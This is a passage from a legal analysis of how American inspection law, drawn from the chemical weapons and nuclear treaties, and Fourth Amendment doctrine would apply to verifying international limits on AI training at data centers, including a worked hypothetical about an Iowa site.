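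Smithson had found similar behavior at American military sites in 1999. On one early visit the inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter. Their hosts would not lend them one or let them buy one nearby, because it would not be approved equipment. American officials also refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent, citing safety. Privately, they admitted that the weights would reveal inaccuracies in the American declaration. The United States consistently received "good", the lowest of three grades for cooperation. Smithson relied partly on anonymous interviews, but she and Tucker both report that officials could limit an inspection without a warrant dispute or a presidential refusal.

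### No challenge inspection by 2026

As of 2026, no member is publicly known to have demanded a challenge inspection, despite suspicions of violations. American intelligence officials told Congress around the turn of the century that Iran had several thousand metric tons of chemical agents, but the United States never asked for an inspection. In February 2026, *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker 2026) reported that the United States, Israel and several allies still judged Iran to have an illicit program.

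Tucker suggested that the United States held back because a demand might expose secret intelligence and Iran might retaliate by demanding an inspection in the United States. China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia had also tried to make the procedure harder to use by arguing that a country must first exhaust every form of consultation, although the Convention treats consultation as an optional alternative. Tucker expected each year of disuse to make the first demand more politically charged and to raise the burden of proof on the accuser.

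Syria later offered a much stronger case for a challenge inspection. On April 7, 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examined a possible demand for one and called it "uncharted territory". The OPCW investigated the attack through a fact-finding mission instead. Its members have nevertheless kept asking its staff to stay ready for challenge inspections, and a July 2025 note traced these requests through successive review conferences (OPCW, 2025).

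As a result, nobody has had to apply for the criminal warrant that Condition 28 requires. Hersey and Ventura's prediction that foreign accusations would rarely amount to probable cause therefore remains untested. It is also impossible to tell how far the President's refusal power has discouraged accusations against other countries. The United States had other reasons to hold back, as did members with no such power in their own law.

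### Whether other countries copied the American exceptions

Critics in the Senate had warned that other governments would copy the exceptions in the Implementation Act. Smithson and Tucker objected to the refusal power, the ban on sending samples abroad, and a rule that reduced the number of plants open to inspection. American industry and government officials had informally agreed with other governments that a mixture containing less than 30 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical would count as a low concentration. Congress raised the threshold to 80 percent, so fewer companies had to report.

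Smithson cited a May 1998 *New York Times* article reporting that two unnamed countries had told the head of the treaty organization they would copy the sample ban. The article appeared five months before the American bill became law. In 2001, Tucker wrote that some governments, "such as India and Russia", had taken steps to duplicate the American provisions. His claim is plausible, since India had passed its own Chemical Weapons Convention Act in 2000. But Tucker did not quote or cite a section of that Act, and he did not say which of the three exceptions India or Russia wanted to copy.

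The evidence that other countries copied American conduct is more specific. Russia and South Korea, which also had chemical weapons to destroy, repeated almost word for word the American reasons for limiting the tagging and sampling of munitions. India objected to weighing equipment, as the United States had. Smithson acknowledged that India could have learned of the American position from documents it saw as a member of the Executive Council. According to Tucker, Iran used the late American declaration as an excuse for its own delay.

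These examples show that American behavior gave other governments convenient arguments. They do not prove that those governments would otherwise have cooperated, and the clearest ones concern weapons depots, not private factories. The more serious prediction, that a country would cite section 6727 to block a challenge inspection, cannot come true until another country demands one. Tucker proposed that President George W. Bush promise not to use the section 6727 power while in office, so that the United States could demand an inspection abroad without inviting the same refusal.

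### *Bond v. United States*

The Implementation Act reached the Supreme Court over its criminal ban on chemical weapons, not its inspection provisions. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her close friend Myrlinda Haynes. In 2006 and 2007 Bond repeatedly spread two irritating chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob. She had stolen one from her employer and bought the other online. Haynes avoided them except once, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water.

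Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. The Act's definition covers any chemical that can harm people or animals, unless the user has a peaceful or otherwise permitted purpose. Bond pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal, and received a six-year sentence. She argued that her offense was a matter for Pennsylvania and that a treaty could not give Congress power over it.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices ruled for Bond, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six, avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly. He wrote that preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard". He reasoned that ordinary crime is mainly the responsibility of the states, so the Court should not assume Congress meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons offense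 unless Congress clearly said so.

Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito thought that the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct and was unconstitutional as applied to her. They challenged the broad view of federal power associated with *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). There the Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, reasoning that if a treaty is valid, Congress may pass the laws needed to carry it out. Scalia and Thomas argued that Congress's power to help the President make treaties does not include a general power to implement them. All three would also have limited treaties to matters of genuine international concern. Alito accepted that real chemical weapons were such a matter but thought that a poisoning between neighbors was not.

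The majority did not overrule *Missouri v. Holland*, so the three justices' view is not law. Even if it became law, routine inspections would probably survive. Congress has separate power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce, which clearly covers a company that makes hundreds of tons of industrial chemicals for sale. A challenge inspection of a private home would be more vulnerable, because the treaty might be the government's only basis for it.

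The majority's narrow reading has the smaller but immediate effect of limiting what counts as a violation of the Act, and so what can justify a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. Evidence of shells filled with chemical agent or a hidden stock of nerve agent would still be enough, but evidence that someone used a toxic chemical in a local quarrel probably would not.

### The test ban and the biological weapons protocol

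The United States did not bring either of the next two major inspection agreements into force. Clinton signed the first, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in 1996. It forbids all nuclear explosions. A member that suspects a test can request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a vote stops it. The test ban treaty's rule better protects countries from weak accusations but also makes it easier for a country's friends to block an inspection.

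The Senate rejected the treaty on October 13, 1999, with 48 senators voting for it, 51 against and one present. Approval required two thirds. Opponents mainly doubted that monitors could detect small explosions and that the United States could maintain its warheads without testing them. The vote is therefore poor evidence about senators' views on searches of private property. But it shows that a detailed inspection system did not by itself win Republican votes, even though 29 Republicans had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention two and a half years earlier.

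The second agreement, a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, never reached the Senate. The convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system, and in the 1990s its members began negotiating the protocol to add one. The draft provided for declarations, visits to declared facilities and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected it, and the negotiations collapsed.

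In its 2022 report, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the United States rejected the protocol because it would not have increased confidence that members were obeying the ban, would have endangered national security and confidential business information, and would have harmed existing barriers against proliferation. Drug companies also opposed routine visits, which chemical makers had supported. A biological agent can be grown from a tiny sample in ordinary laboratory equipment, so an inspector can learn less from stocks and production totals than at a chemical plant. The American refusal came before any court or senator had to consider a warrant, because the President can stop a treaty by declining to sign it.

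### The nuclear Additional Protocol

The United States later accepted a system of inspections at private sites. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons lets five countries, including the United States, keep nuclear weapons for the time being, and requires other members to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian nuclear activities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear program. The agency then drew up a model Additional Protocol, which gave it more information and wider access. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the older safeguards agreement requires access only to declared nuclear sites, while the Protocol covers the whole nuclear fuel cycle and can extend access to undeclared places.

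The United States had no duty to accept the Protocol. According to the NRC, the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants, the government wanted to show other countries that American nuclear companies would carry the same burdens as theirs. The United States signed its version on June 12, 1998, and the Senate consented in March 2004. Congress passed an implementing law in December 2006, and President Bush made the Commerce Department responsible for obtaining warrants in February 2008. The Protocol took effect on January 6, 2009. By passing the law before then, the United States avoided the mistake it had made with chemical weapons, when it promised to admit inspectors before it had a law for getting them in.

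The 2006 law borrows much from the Implementation Act, including the owner's right to refuse consent without giving a reason and the maximum civil fine for willfully blocking an authorized visit. But the two laws differ in several ways.

| Question | Chemical inspections (1998 law) | Nuclear visits (2006 law) |
|---|---|---|
| What warrant does a visit based on suspicion require? | A criminal warrant | An administrative warrant with probable cause |
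| Can officials enter with neither consent nor a warrant? | No | Sometimes, on two hours' notice or less |
| Where does the security exception come from? | American statute only | The agreement itself, and the statute |
| Can inspectors' nationality exclude them? | The President may object to individual inspectors | The law bars nationals of countries on the American list of terrorism sponsors |
| What can the government withhold from public records requests? | Confidential business information | All information it acquires under the Protocol |

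### Warrants for nuclear visits

If an owner refuses a visit, officials may ask a federal judge for an administrative warrant. Their affidavit must state that the Protocol is in force and covers the location, and that the visit has a permitted purpose and follows the Protocol's rules on access. It must also list the items, documents and areas involved and the expected times, and assure the judge that the inspectors will stay within the limits on what they may do and collect. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly, as under the chemical law.

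The law also requires officials to explain why the location was selected. They can show that the choice followed a reasonable general plan based on specific neutral criteria, as *Camara* and *Barlow's* allow. Or they can show that specific evidence gives probable cause to believe that a required report is wrong or incomplete and that the location contains evidence of the violation.

The second option offers a compromise that the chemical law lacks. Officials who suspect a particular site still need real evidence, so the owner keeps the most important protection of a criminal warrant. But they need evidence only of a faulty report, not that anyone is building a weapon, which would be much harder for an inspector to know in advance. The chemical law also punishes reporting offenses, but it has no separate warrant provision for them.

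The exception for short notice is less clear. When inspectors are already visiting a nuclear site, the Protocol lets them request access to another part of it on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The law allows American officials to take them in without consent or a warrant "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". This wording does not settle when entry is constitutional. The government would probably rely on the exception for closely regulated industries, because federal licensing of nuclear plants is detailed and Justice Marshall mentioned nuclear power in *Dewey* as a new industry that might qualify. The argument is good for a licensed reactor but weaker for a company that makes specialized parts. No known court decision has tested it.

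Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency can visit an American location outside the national declaration only "as agreed to by the U.S. Government". The United States can therefore decline a doubtful request before it leads to a dispute with the owner, so undeclared locations raise fewer problems than the Protocol's broad reach suggests. The chemical treaty gives the government no such choice over the location of a challenge inspection.

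### The national security exclusion

Article 1(b) of the Protocol lets the United States exclude locations and activities "with direct national security significance", as well as information connected with them. Because this exception is in the agreement itself, the government does not break its commitment to the IAEA by using it, whereas a President who refuses a chemical inspection under section 6727 does break a treaty commitment.

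Congress added further limits. The government may not declare or open to inspection any current or former Defense Department or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. It may not give inspectors classified information. American officials must stay with the inspectors at all times, and the President must have U.S. agencies assess the risk of spying at least every five years. At least 60 days before sending the agency the first declaration or any revision, the President must send Congress a list of the sites involved and certify that the U.S. agencies concerned have examined each one.

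Under these rules, officials make most security decisions before inspectors arrive. They can study a site for weeks and leave it off the list, instead of deciding within hours whether to turn away a team at the airport. Congress also sees the list in advance, while under the chemical law it might not learn of a refusal at all. The disadvantage is that the exclusion can be broad, and nobody outside the American government can check whether excluding a site was justified.

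Other countries tolerated this exclusion because the United States was one of the five recognized nuclear powers. It already had bombs, and inspections of its civilian plants were never meant to prove that it had none. If a country without nuclear weapons claimed the same exclusion, it would defeat the purpose of the inspections.

The law's restrictions on environmental sampling go furthest. Inspectors can collect dust, soil or water to look for traces of nuclear material only if the President first reports that the sampling is necessary to improve the agency's ability to detect secret activities in a country without nuclear weapons. The sampling must not expose sensitive locations or information. Congress also specified that "setting a good example of cooperation" does not count as improving detection, although the law's opening findings justify joining the Protocol largely by the example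 it would set for other countries.

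## Which AI data center inspections are searches

Officials need a warrant, or an exception to the warrant rule, only when they conduct a search. Inspectors who enter a chemical plant over the owner's objection are clearly conducting one. Plans for verifying an AI agreement combine such visits with satellite images, written declarations and devices attached to the chips, and some of these measures are not searches.

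*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into confirming that companies used their declared chips as they reported and making sure that nobody is hiding other chips. Inspectors do the first job mostly inside known buildings, but they begin the second by searching for unknown ones.

Under Supreme Court precedent, officials conduct a search when they either physically intrude on private property to get information or intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The second test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which agents recorded a man's calls with a listening device on the outside of a telephone booth.

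### Satellite and thermal images

Overhead images could show a data center's size, its cooling equipment and generators, and whether the site is growing, but not what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

The main ruling on aerial pictures is the Supreme Court's *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). Dow had refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect its 2,000-acre plant in Michigan a second time. The agency then hired a photographer to fly over the plant, at heights down to 1,200 feet, without seeking a warrant. The Court held by five votes to four that taking the pictures was not a search. The aircraft was in public airspace, the camera was a type that mapmakers commonly used, and the pictures showed only outdoor areas, although magnification revealed power lines half an inch thick.

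The same reasoning covers aerial photographs of a data center's roof and grounds. Whether it covers satellite images is less certain, because the Court said that using advanced equipment "not generally available to the public", such as satellite technology, might require a warrant. That reservation is much weaker now that companies sell detailed satellite images to anyone. A treaty partner could also use its own satellites, and the Fourth Amendment does not restrict a foreign government that does so without American help.

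The Supreme Court also assumed that governments do not usually want a company's trade secrets, and suggested that Dow might have a claim for compensation if the government used the photographs to compete with it. Under an AI treaty, American officials might share images with a foreign government whose companies compete with the data center's owner. Sharing the images could give the owner a claim under the Fifth Amendment, but it would not make taking them a search.

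Thermal imaging is harder to classify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat. In the leading case, *Danny Lee Kyllo, Petitioner v. United States* (2001), federal agents had parked near Kyllo's house in Oregon in 1992 and scanned it with a thermal imager. The garage roof and one wall were unusually hot, which suggested that he was growing marijuana under strong lamps. Justice Scalia wrote for a majority of five that the scan was a search, because the agents had used a device that was not in general public use to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by entering.

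Scalia distinguished *Dow* because an industrial complex lacks the home's special protection. He did not say whether officials may scan a commercial building. A data center's owner could argue that *Dow* recognized a company's privacy inside its covered buildings and that heat reveals activity there. The government could answer that the owner deliberately releases the heat outdoors, through equipment anyone can photograph, and that the heat shows only roughly how heavily the data center is being used. The government has the better argument, but no ruling discussed here settles the point.

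Officials could also get electricity records from the local utility. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records of his transactions. A court would probably apply this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, to a company's electricity bills. The bills would be useful mainly for finding large sites. According to Ansari, power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

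### Declarations and chip counts

Owners would have to tell the government what chips they have and where they keep them. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are advanced Nvidia chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the reporting duty would cover far more than the largest AI companies.

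A declaration contains only what the owner reports, and no official enters the building to collect it. The nearest precedents are *See*, on demands for records, and *Patel*, which left in place hotels' duty to keep guest registers. By inference, a law could require companies to report the number, type and location of their chips without a warrant. An open-ended demand for everything a company knows about its computing would be much easier to challenge.

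Inspectors would visit data centers to check the declarations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe teams that count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. They think such visits could begin immediately because no new technology is needed. The law is also clearest on this measure. Under *See* and *Barlow's*, officials who enter the nonpublic part of a business without consent conduct a search, even if they only count the machines.

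Inspectors may have to handle equipment to count chips. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), an officer who was lawfully in an apartment moved a turntable to read its serial number, and the Supreme Court held that moving it was a further search. The case concerned a home, but its reasoning suggests that a warrant for a chip count should expressly let inspectors open servers and read serial numbers.

Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that could prove their location by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world. Inspectors would not need to visit, and the chips might reveal only a general location. But the government would be requiring a tracking device inside private property. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Court held that officials conducted a search when they used a radio beeper to learn that a container was inside a private home. It is uncertain whether this rule extends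 to a chip in a commercial building, but an owner would have a stronger case if the chip reported its exact position.

### Gates and interior cameras

Like the Soviet inspectors at Magna, inspectors at a data center could watch the exits to check that trucks were not removing chips. An official who counts trucks from a public road is not conducting a search, because under *Barlow's*, inspectors may observe whatever the public can observe. Opening a truck to inspect its cargo is a search, since the Fourth Amendment protects vehicles and goods as well as buildings.

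Attaching a tracker to the truck is also a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers put a GPS device on a suspect's car. Five justices held that this was a search because the officers had physically intruded on the vehicle. An overlapping group of five reasoned that long-term tracking invaded the driver's privacy, even though he drove on public roads. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority applied that reasoning to seven days of a suspect's cell-phone location records, because such records reveal a person's life in detail.

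A permanent camera on a public street outside the gate falls between these cases. It records one place and does not follow anyone. A company would therefore have a weak objection to a camera that records only deliveries. Employees would have a stronger objection if officials used months of footage to log their arrivals, departures and visitors.

Officials might instead ask a technology company to identify people whose phones were near a suspected site. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) governs such requests. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia obtained Google's location data for every phone within 150 meters of a credit union during one hour. The initial data covered 19 users, and police then got more data on nine of them and the names of three. The Court held that obtaining the data was a search, even though Google held the records and the police received at most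 two hours of any user's movements. It left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Cameras inside the building would reveal much more than cameras at the gate. Inspectors could use them to confirm that nobody had removed a rack, but the cameras would also record the layout and the people who work there. Under *Dow*, the company has a privacy interest inside the building, and under *Jones*, the government conducts a search when it installs a device on private property to gather information. A court would therefore very likely call interior cameras a search.

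### Network monitoring

Baker and colleagues propose two kinds of device that could check the chips' work from outside the chips. Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange, so inspectors could compare the traffic with the company's declaration. Sensors would measure physical signs of activity, such as power use. Both could be added to existing chips, but the engineering is unfinished, and a determined government could probably evade the devices for now.

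A network tap resembles the listening device in *Katz*. In *Dow*, the Supreme Court warned that a device able to record confidential discussions of trade secrets through walls would raise "far more serious questions" than an aerial camera. Data moving between AI chips can include a company's training methods and its customers' files, so a court would almost certainly treat the tap as a search. The power sensor reveals less, but officials would still have to enter the building to install it.

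Supporters of the taps could answer that inspectors need not see the traffic, because a sealed device could analyze it internally and report only whether it matched the declared work. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed a drug dog to sniff a lawfully stopped car because the sniff could reveal only contraband. That comparison gives the taps some support, but a tap has to copy a lot of lawful information before it can report a result. The Court also stressed in *Chatrie* that whether officials have conducted a search does not depend on what they find. Internal analysis would therefore help show that the search was reasonable, but the tap would probably still be a search.

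Inspectors might avoid reading the traffic if the rules instead limited how much data can move in and out of a group of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text answers to users, but it could not support a large training run spread across many groups. The limit is a rule about equipment rather than a search, though inspectors would need physical access to confirm it. They would not need to see any code.

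### Training logs and code

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover runs smaller than those used to train many existing models.

A company could show that it stayed below the limit by keeping a log of what each chip did. Scher and Thiergart explain that inspectors would check the log and then assess whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden run. Inspectors might repeat part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trusted, or get temporary access to the code. This would expose the company's most valuable secrets, including its methods, training data and perhaps the model itself.

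An administrative subpoena may be enough under *Patel* for officials to demand the logs from the company that keeps them. Inspectors who copy code from the servers during a visit are searching the company's papers or effects, so their permission to enter must cover the copying.

The warrant in *Chatrie* let police choose which users to examine more closely at the second and third steps, with almost no rules to guide them. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have held those steps unlawful, but the majority left the question to the appeals court. Inspectors who collect every log from a data center and then decide for themselves which files to open would face the same objection. A judge could reduce the problem by approving the selection rules in advance.

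### Suspected undeclared clusters

Scher and colleagues would use supply records, intelligence, electricity data and whistleblowers to look for hidden chips, and then use challenge inspections. Scher and Thiergart doubt that governments can reliably spot secret data centers, so they would rather track chips from the factory onward. If a shipment disappeared, inspectors might want to enter its last known address.

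That entry is a search, and it raises the same difficulty as a challenge inspection at a chemical plant. The address might not be a data center, since seventeen H100s can fit in a small office, a university laboratory or a house. At a house, *Kyllo* applies directly, so officials would need a warrant even to scan the walls for heat. The agents in that case had used the scan, along with tips and utility bills, to get a warrant to enter. The Court sent the case back for a judge to decide whether the other evidence alone justified the warrant. An unlawful scan could likewise undermine a later warrant to inspect a suspected cluster.

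An employee who reports a hidden cluster on her own initiative does not conduct a government search. But under *Skinner*, the Fourth Amendment applies to searches by private people acting as the government's agents. If officials told the employee to copy her employer's files, a court could treat the copying as a government search.

### Whose rights an inspection affects

At an AI data center, one company may own the building, another may rent the chips, and millions of people may send data through those chips. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so one party's consent to an inspection does not necessarily settle the others' objections. In his dissent in *Chatrie*, Justice Alito cited *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978) for the rule that a defendant cannot suppress evidence by relying on someone else's rights.

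The building's owner can object to entry, interior cameras and equipment on the power supply. An AI company that leases a locked hall can probably object too, even if the owner lets the inspectors in. Camara was a tenant, and Justice Gorsuch wrote in *Chatrie* that tenants have Fourth Amendment rights without owning the property. A company that rents computing time by the hour has no room of its own to protect, so it would have to rely on its rights in its data.

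In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court said that people reasonably regard emails, documents and photographs as their own even when Google stores them. An AI company could argue by analogy that its code and models on rented servers are private. The argument is good but untested. *Chatrie* concerned a person's phone location, and businesses usually receive less protection than individuals.

Ansari notes that cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, already keep their own records of what hardware each customer uses, for how long, and with how much power and network capacity. Under *Miller*, the AI company probably could not object if the cloud company handed over these records, but the cloud company could object for itself, as the hotel owners did in *Patel*.

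The rights of ordinary users are the least settled. Network taps and detailed logs could expose their questions, medical information or business documents. *Chatrie* suggests that users keep some privacy in such material. But Pennsylvania's highest court found in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole. Alito asked in *Chatrie* whether police would now need a warrant for search and purchase histories, but the majority did not decide.

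Inspectors could reduce the constitutional conflict by relying on power and network measurements instead of users' files. Ansari reports that software using such measurements identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Treaty inspectors would need the software to detect training by companies that disguise their work, but nobody has systematically tested it against such companies.

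### Why permanent monitoring is harder to justify

Some proposals would give inspectors continuing access to the chips, and cameras and taps would operate around the clock. Inside the building, a one-day visit and a permanent camera are both searches, but the government must do different things to make each one reasonable.

A warrant has to limit a search, and the Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie* that judges usually consider both the area and the length of time it covers. A visit to count chips ends when the count is done, but for a permanent camera, a judge would have to approve years of searches in advance, whatever happens in the meantime. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Court struck down a law that let judges authorize two months of eavesdropping on a single showing of probable cause, which it compared to a series of separate searches. The police in that case had placed recorders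 in private offices, so the ruling is closely relevant to long-term monitoring of a business.

A permanent record also lets officials look backward. If a camera stores a year of footage, inspectors can later examine any hour of it, including hours when they had no reason to watch. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that it had taken only two hours of data. The majority replied that choosing a short period from a complete record is "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit". So a promise to review only small parts of the footage would not answer the objection.

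Permanent equipment also occupies the owner's property. As with the cable equipment in *Loretto*, a camera bolted to a data center's wall could give the owner a claim for payment, even if a judge found the monitoring reasonable.

The government has a serious argument for constant monitoring, because a company could start a forbidden training run the day after inspectors leave, and occasional visits might miss it. A sensor that measures only power could also reveal less than a team of engineers walking through the building. But even the monitoring at Magna had a time limit, and these points support monitoring only for a fixed period, with limits on what the devices record and a new decision by a judge before each renewal.

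### The legal status of each measure

This table assumes that American officials carry out or assist the measure and that the affected party has not consented.

| Measure | What it reveals | Is it a search? | Whose rights | Ruling or inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs | Size, cooling equipment, construction | No | Building owner | Ruling: *Dow* |
| Satellite images | Much the same | Probably not | Building owner | Inference: *Dow* left satellites open |
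| Thermal image of a data center | Heat, and so rough activity | Probably not | Building owner | Inference from *Dow* and *Kyllo* |
| Thermal image of a home | Heat from a possible hidden cluster | Yes | Resident | Ruling: *Kyllo* |
| Declarations | Number, type and location of chips | Probably not, if the demand is limited | Building owner, AI company | Inference from *See* and *Patel* |
| Chip count inside | Whether the declaration is true | Yes | Building owner, AI company with leased space | Ruling for entry: *See*, *Barlow's*; inference for a leased hall |
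| Watching the gate from a public road | Deliveries and departures | No for a short watch; unsettled for lasting records of employees | Building owner, employees | Ruling for public observation: *Barlow's*; inference for lasting records |
| Tracker on a truck | Where the truck goes | Yes | Truck's owner or user | Ruling: *Jones* |
| Phone location records | Who was at the site | Yes | Phone users | Ruling: *Chatrie* |
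| Interior cameras | Movement of chips and staff | Very likely | Building owner, AI company, employees | Inference from *Dow* and *Jones* |
| Network taps | The chips' work, possibly users' data | Almost certainly | AI company, customers | Inference from *Katz* and *Dow* |
| Logs demanded from the company that keeps them | Length and size of training runs | Yes, but a subpoena with prior review may be enough | Company that keeps the logs | Inference from *Patel* |
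| Code and data on rented servers | Methods, models, users' files | Probably | AI company, customers | Inference from *Chatrie*; rights in search records remain disputed |
| Entry to a suspected cluster | Hidden chips | Yes | Occupant | Ruling: *Camara* for homes, *See* for businesses |

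## The chemical inspection law applied to a data center

The closest American model for inspecting AI data centers under a treaty is the Implementation Act's procedure for chemical plants. An invented site in Iowa can show how much of that procedure would carry over. Dunmore Data owns the building and 20,000 chips, each as powerful as Nvidia's H100. All the chips are in a locked hall that Dunmore rents to Pellam AI, which trains and runs models. In this example, the United States has joined a treaty with the limits that Scher and colleagues proposed, which forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Congress has copied the chemical law and changed little except the subject.

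Dunmore has registered the site. Pellam has declared that it uses the chips mainly to answer customers' questions with existing models and will carry out one approved training run of 5 × 10²³ operations this year. The treaty body's software then picks the site at random for a routine inspection. Dunmore agrees to admit the team, but Pellam refuses.

The chemical law does not clearly cover this disagreement. Under the U.S. Code, officials seek the consent of "the owner or the operator, occupant, or agent in charge", and need no warrant once they have it. Read literally, the law would let inspectors into Pellam's hall with only Dunmore's consent. A court would probably reject that reading, because a tenant has its own Fourth Amendment rights. A law for data centers should require consent from everyone whose space or files the inspectors want to examine, and a warrant if any of them refuses.

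### The affidavit for a routine inspection

Because Pellam has refused, American officials go to a federal judge with a sworn statement covering the same eight points as one for a chemical plant.

| What the affidavit must show | At Dunmore | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty is in force for the United States | The President has ratified it | Yes |
| The site must file reports and is open to routine inspection | The hall holds more than 16 H100s and is on the register | Yes |
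| The inspection has a purpose the law allows | Inspectors will count the chips and check that Pellam has declared all its large training runs | Yes, with the right wording |
| The items, documents and areas that officials want to search or seize | The hall, its racks and serial numbers, a year of chip logs, and the code for certain runs | Only partly, because the law excludes research data |
| The inspection stays within the yearly limits | This is the site's first visit this year and the country's 14th | Yes, but the limits leave long gaps |
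| The treaty body selected the site under the treaty's procedures | Its software drew the site at random, with better odds for sites with more chips | Yes |
| The earliest start and latest finish | 8 a.m. on Tuesday and 8 a.m. on Saturday | Yes for a visit, no for permanent monitoring |
| The length of the visit is within the treaty's limit | 96 hours, as at a Schedule 2 chemical site | Yes for a visit, no for permanent monitoring |

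The register is easy to copy, and a current bill contains a usable definition of a site. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, would treat connected buildings and equipment under common ownership or control as one data center, even if several tenants use it. For inspections, however, Congress should register each tenant's chips separately. The chemical law generally allows only one routine visit per site each year, so inspecting one tenant could otherwise rule out routine visits to the others for the rest of the calendar year.

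At most chemical plants, the stated purpose of an inspection is to check that the plant's activities match its declaration. At private Schedule 1 plants, it is also to verify that nobody is making an undeclared Schedule 1 agent. The data center law should follow the Schedule 1 wording, because the inspectors' main concern is that Pellam may have left a training run out of its declaration.

Random selection would satisfy the *Camara* standard for a data center as it does for a chemical plant. The treaty body could also make the selection easier for a judge to check by numbering every site and choosing among them with a published formula and a public random draw. The judge could then repeat the calculation instead of relying on an official's word that the software worked.

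### The exclusion of research data

Chemical inspectors can usually do without a company's research because stocks, equipment and shipments show what a plant has made. At Pellam, the evidence of compliance and the research are largely the same material. A training run produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The code, training data and log of the run show how Pellam produced the weights, and are also its most valuable research.

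The chemical law keeps inspectors away from research data "unless required by the Convention". If a data center law used the same words, inspectors would argue that they cannot verify a limit on training without the training records. Pellam would answer that a chip count and electricity readings are enough. The judge would have to settle a technical dispute that Congress had left open.

One point in the inspectors' favor is that a forbidden run would use little of the hall's chip time. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100, all 20,000 chips together would reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours, or 0.4 percent of the hall's chip time in a year. To rule out a forbidden run from the logs alone, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6 percent of the year's chip time. A chip count would not help, because the same chips can do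 both permitted and forbidden work.

Other exclusions in the chemical law would also hinder inspectors. It shields financial and pricing data, but Dunmore's invoices to Pellam could show how many chip-hours Pellam rented, which would help check Pellam's own logs. It also shields personnel data. Scher and colleagues propose restricting some research into AI algorithms as well as large training runs, and verifying compliance partly through interviews. Inspectors could not easily choose whom to interview without knowing who works on what.

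Congress should therefore replace the general exclusion with specific rules for each type of record. Inspectors could always see chip logs and the quantities on rental invoices, with prices blacked out. They could open code only for runs selected by a fixed rule, such as the three largest runs and five others chosen at random. They could not copy the weights or read customers' questions. A judge could write these limits into a warrant without deciding how AI research works.

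Pellam should also have a chance to object before inspectors open its code. The chemical law's *ex parte* procedure is acceptable for counting chips, where surprise matters and the intrusion is small. The judge could authorize the count at once, order Pellam to preserve its files, and hear both sides about the code a day later.

### End dates and yearly limits

A warrant under the chemical law has a start and an end date. Inspectors may enter more than once between those dates, because the law requires a new notice for each inspection but not for each entry. Congress could therefore allow a week of daily visits on a single warrant. The same procedure could not cover the continuing physical access that Scher and colleagues want at first, because the law also requires inspectors to finish with "reasonable promptness". Permanent cameras or sensors would need a separate section with its own time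 limits.

The limit of one visit a year is a bigger weakness at a data center than at a chemical plant. A company that switches to making nerve agent has to buy ingredients and store or ship the product. Pellam could do a forbidden run on the chips it already has and keep the weights on a disk. The run would take only 35 hours, and if inspectors came in February, Pellam would know that no routine inspection could follow for ten months.

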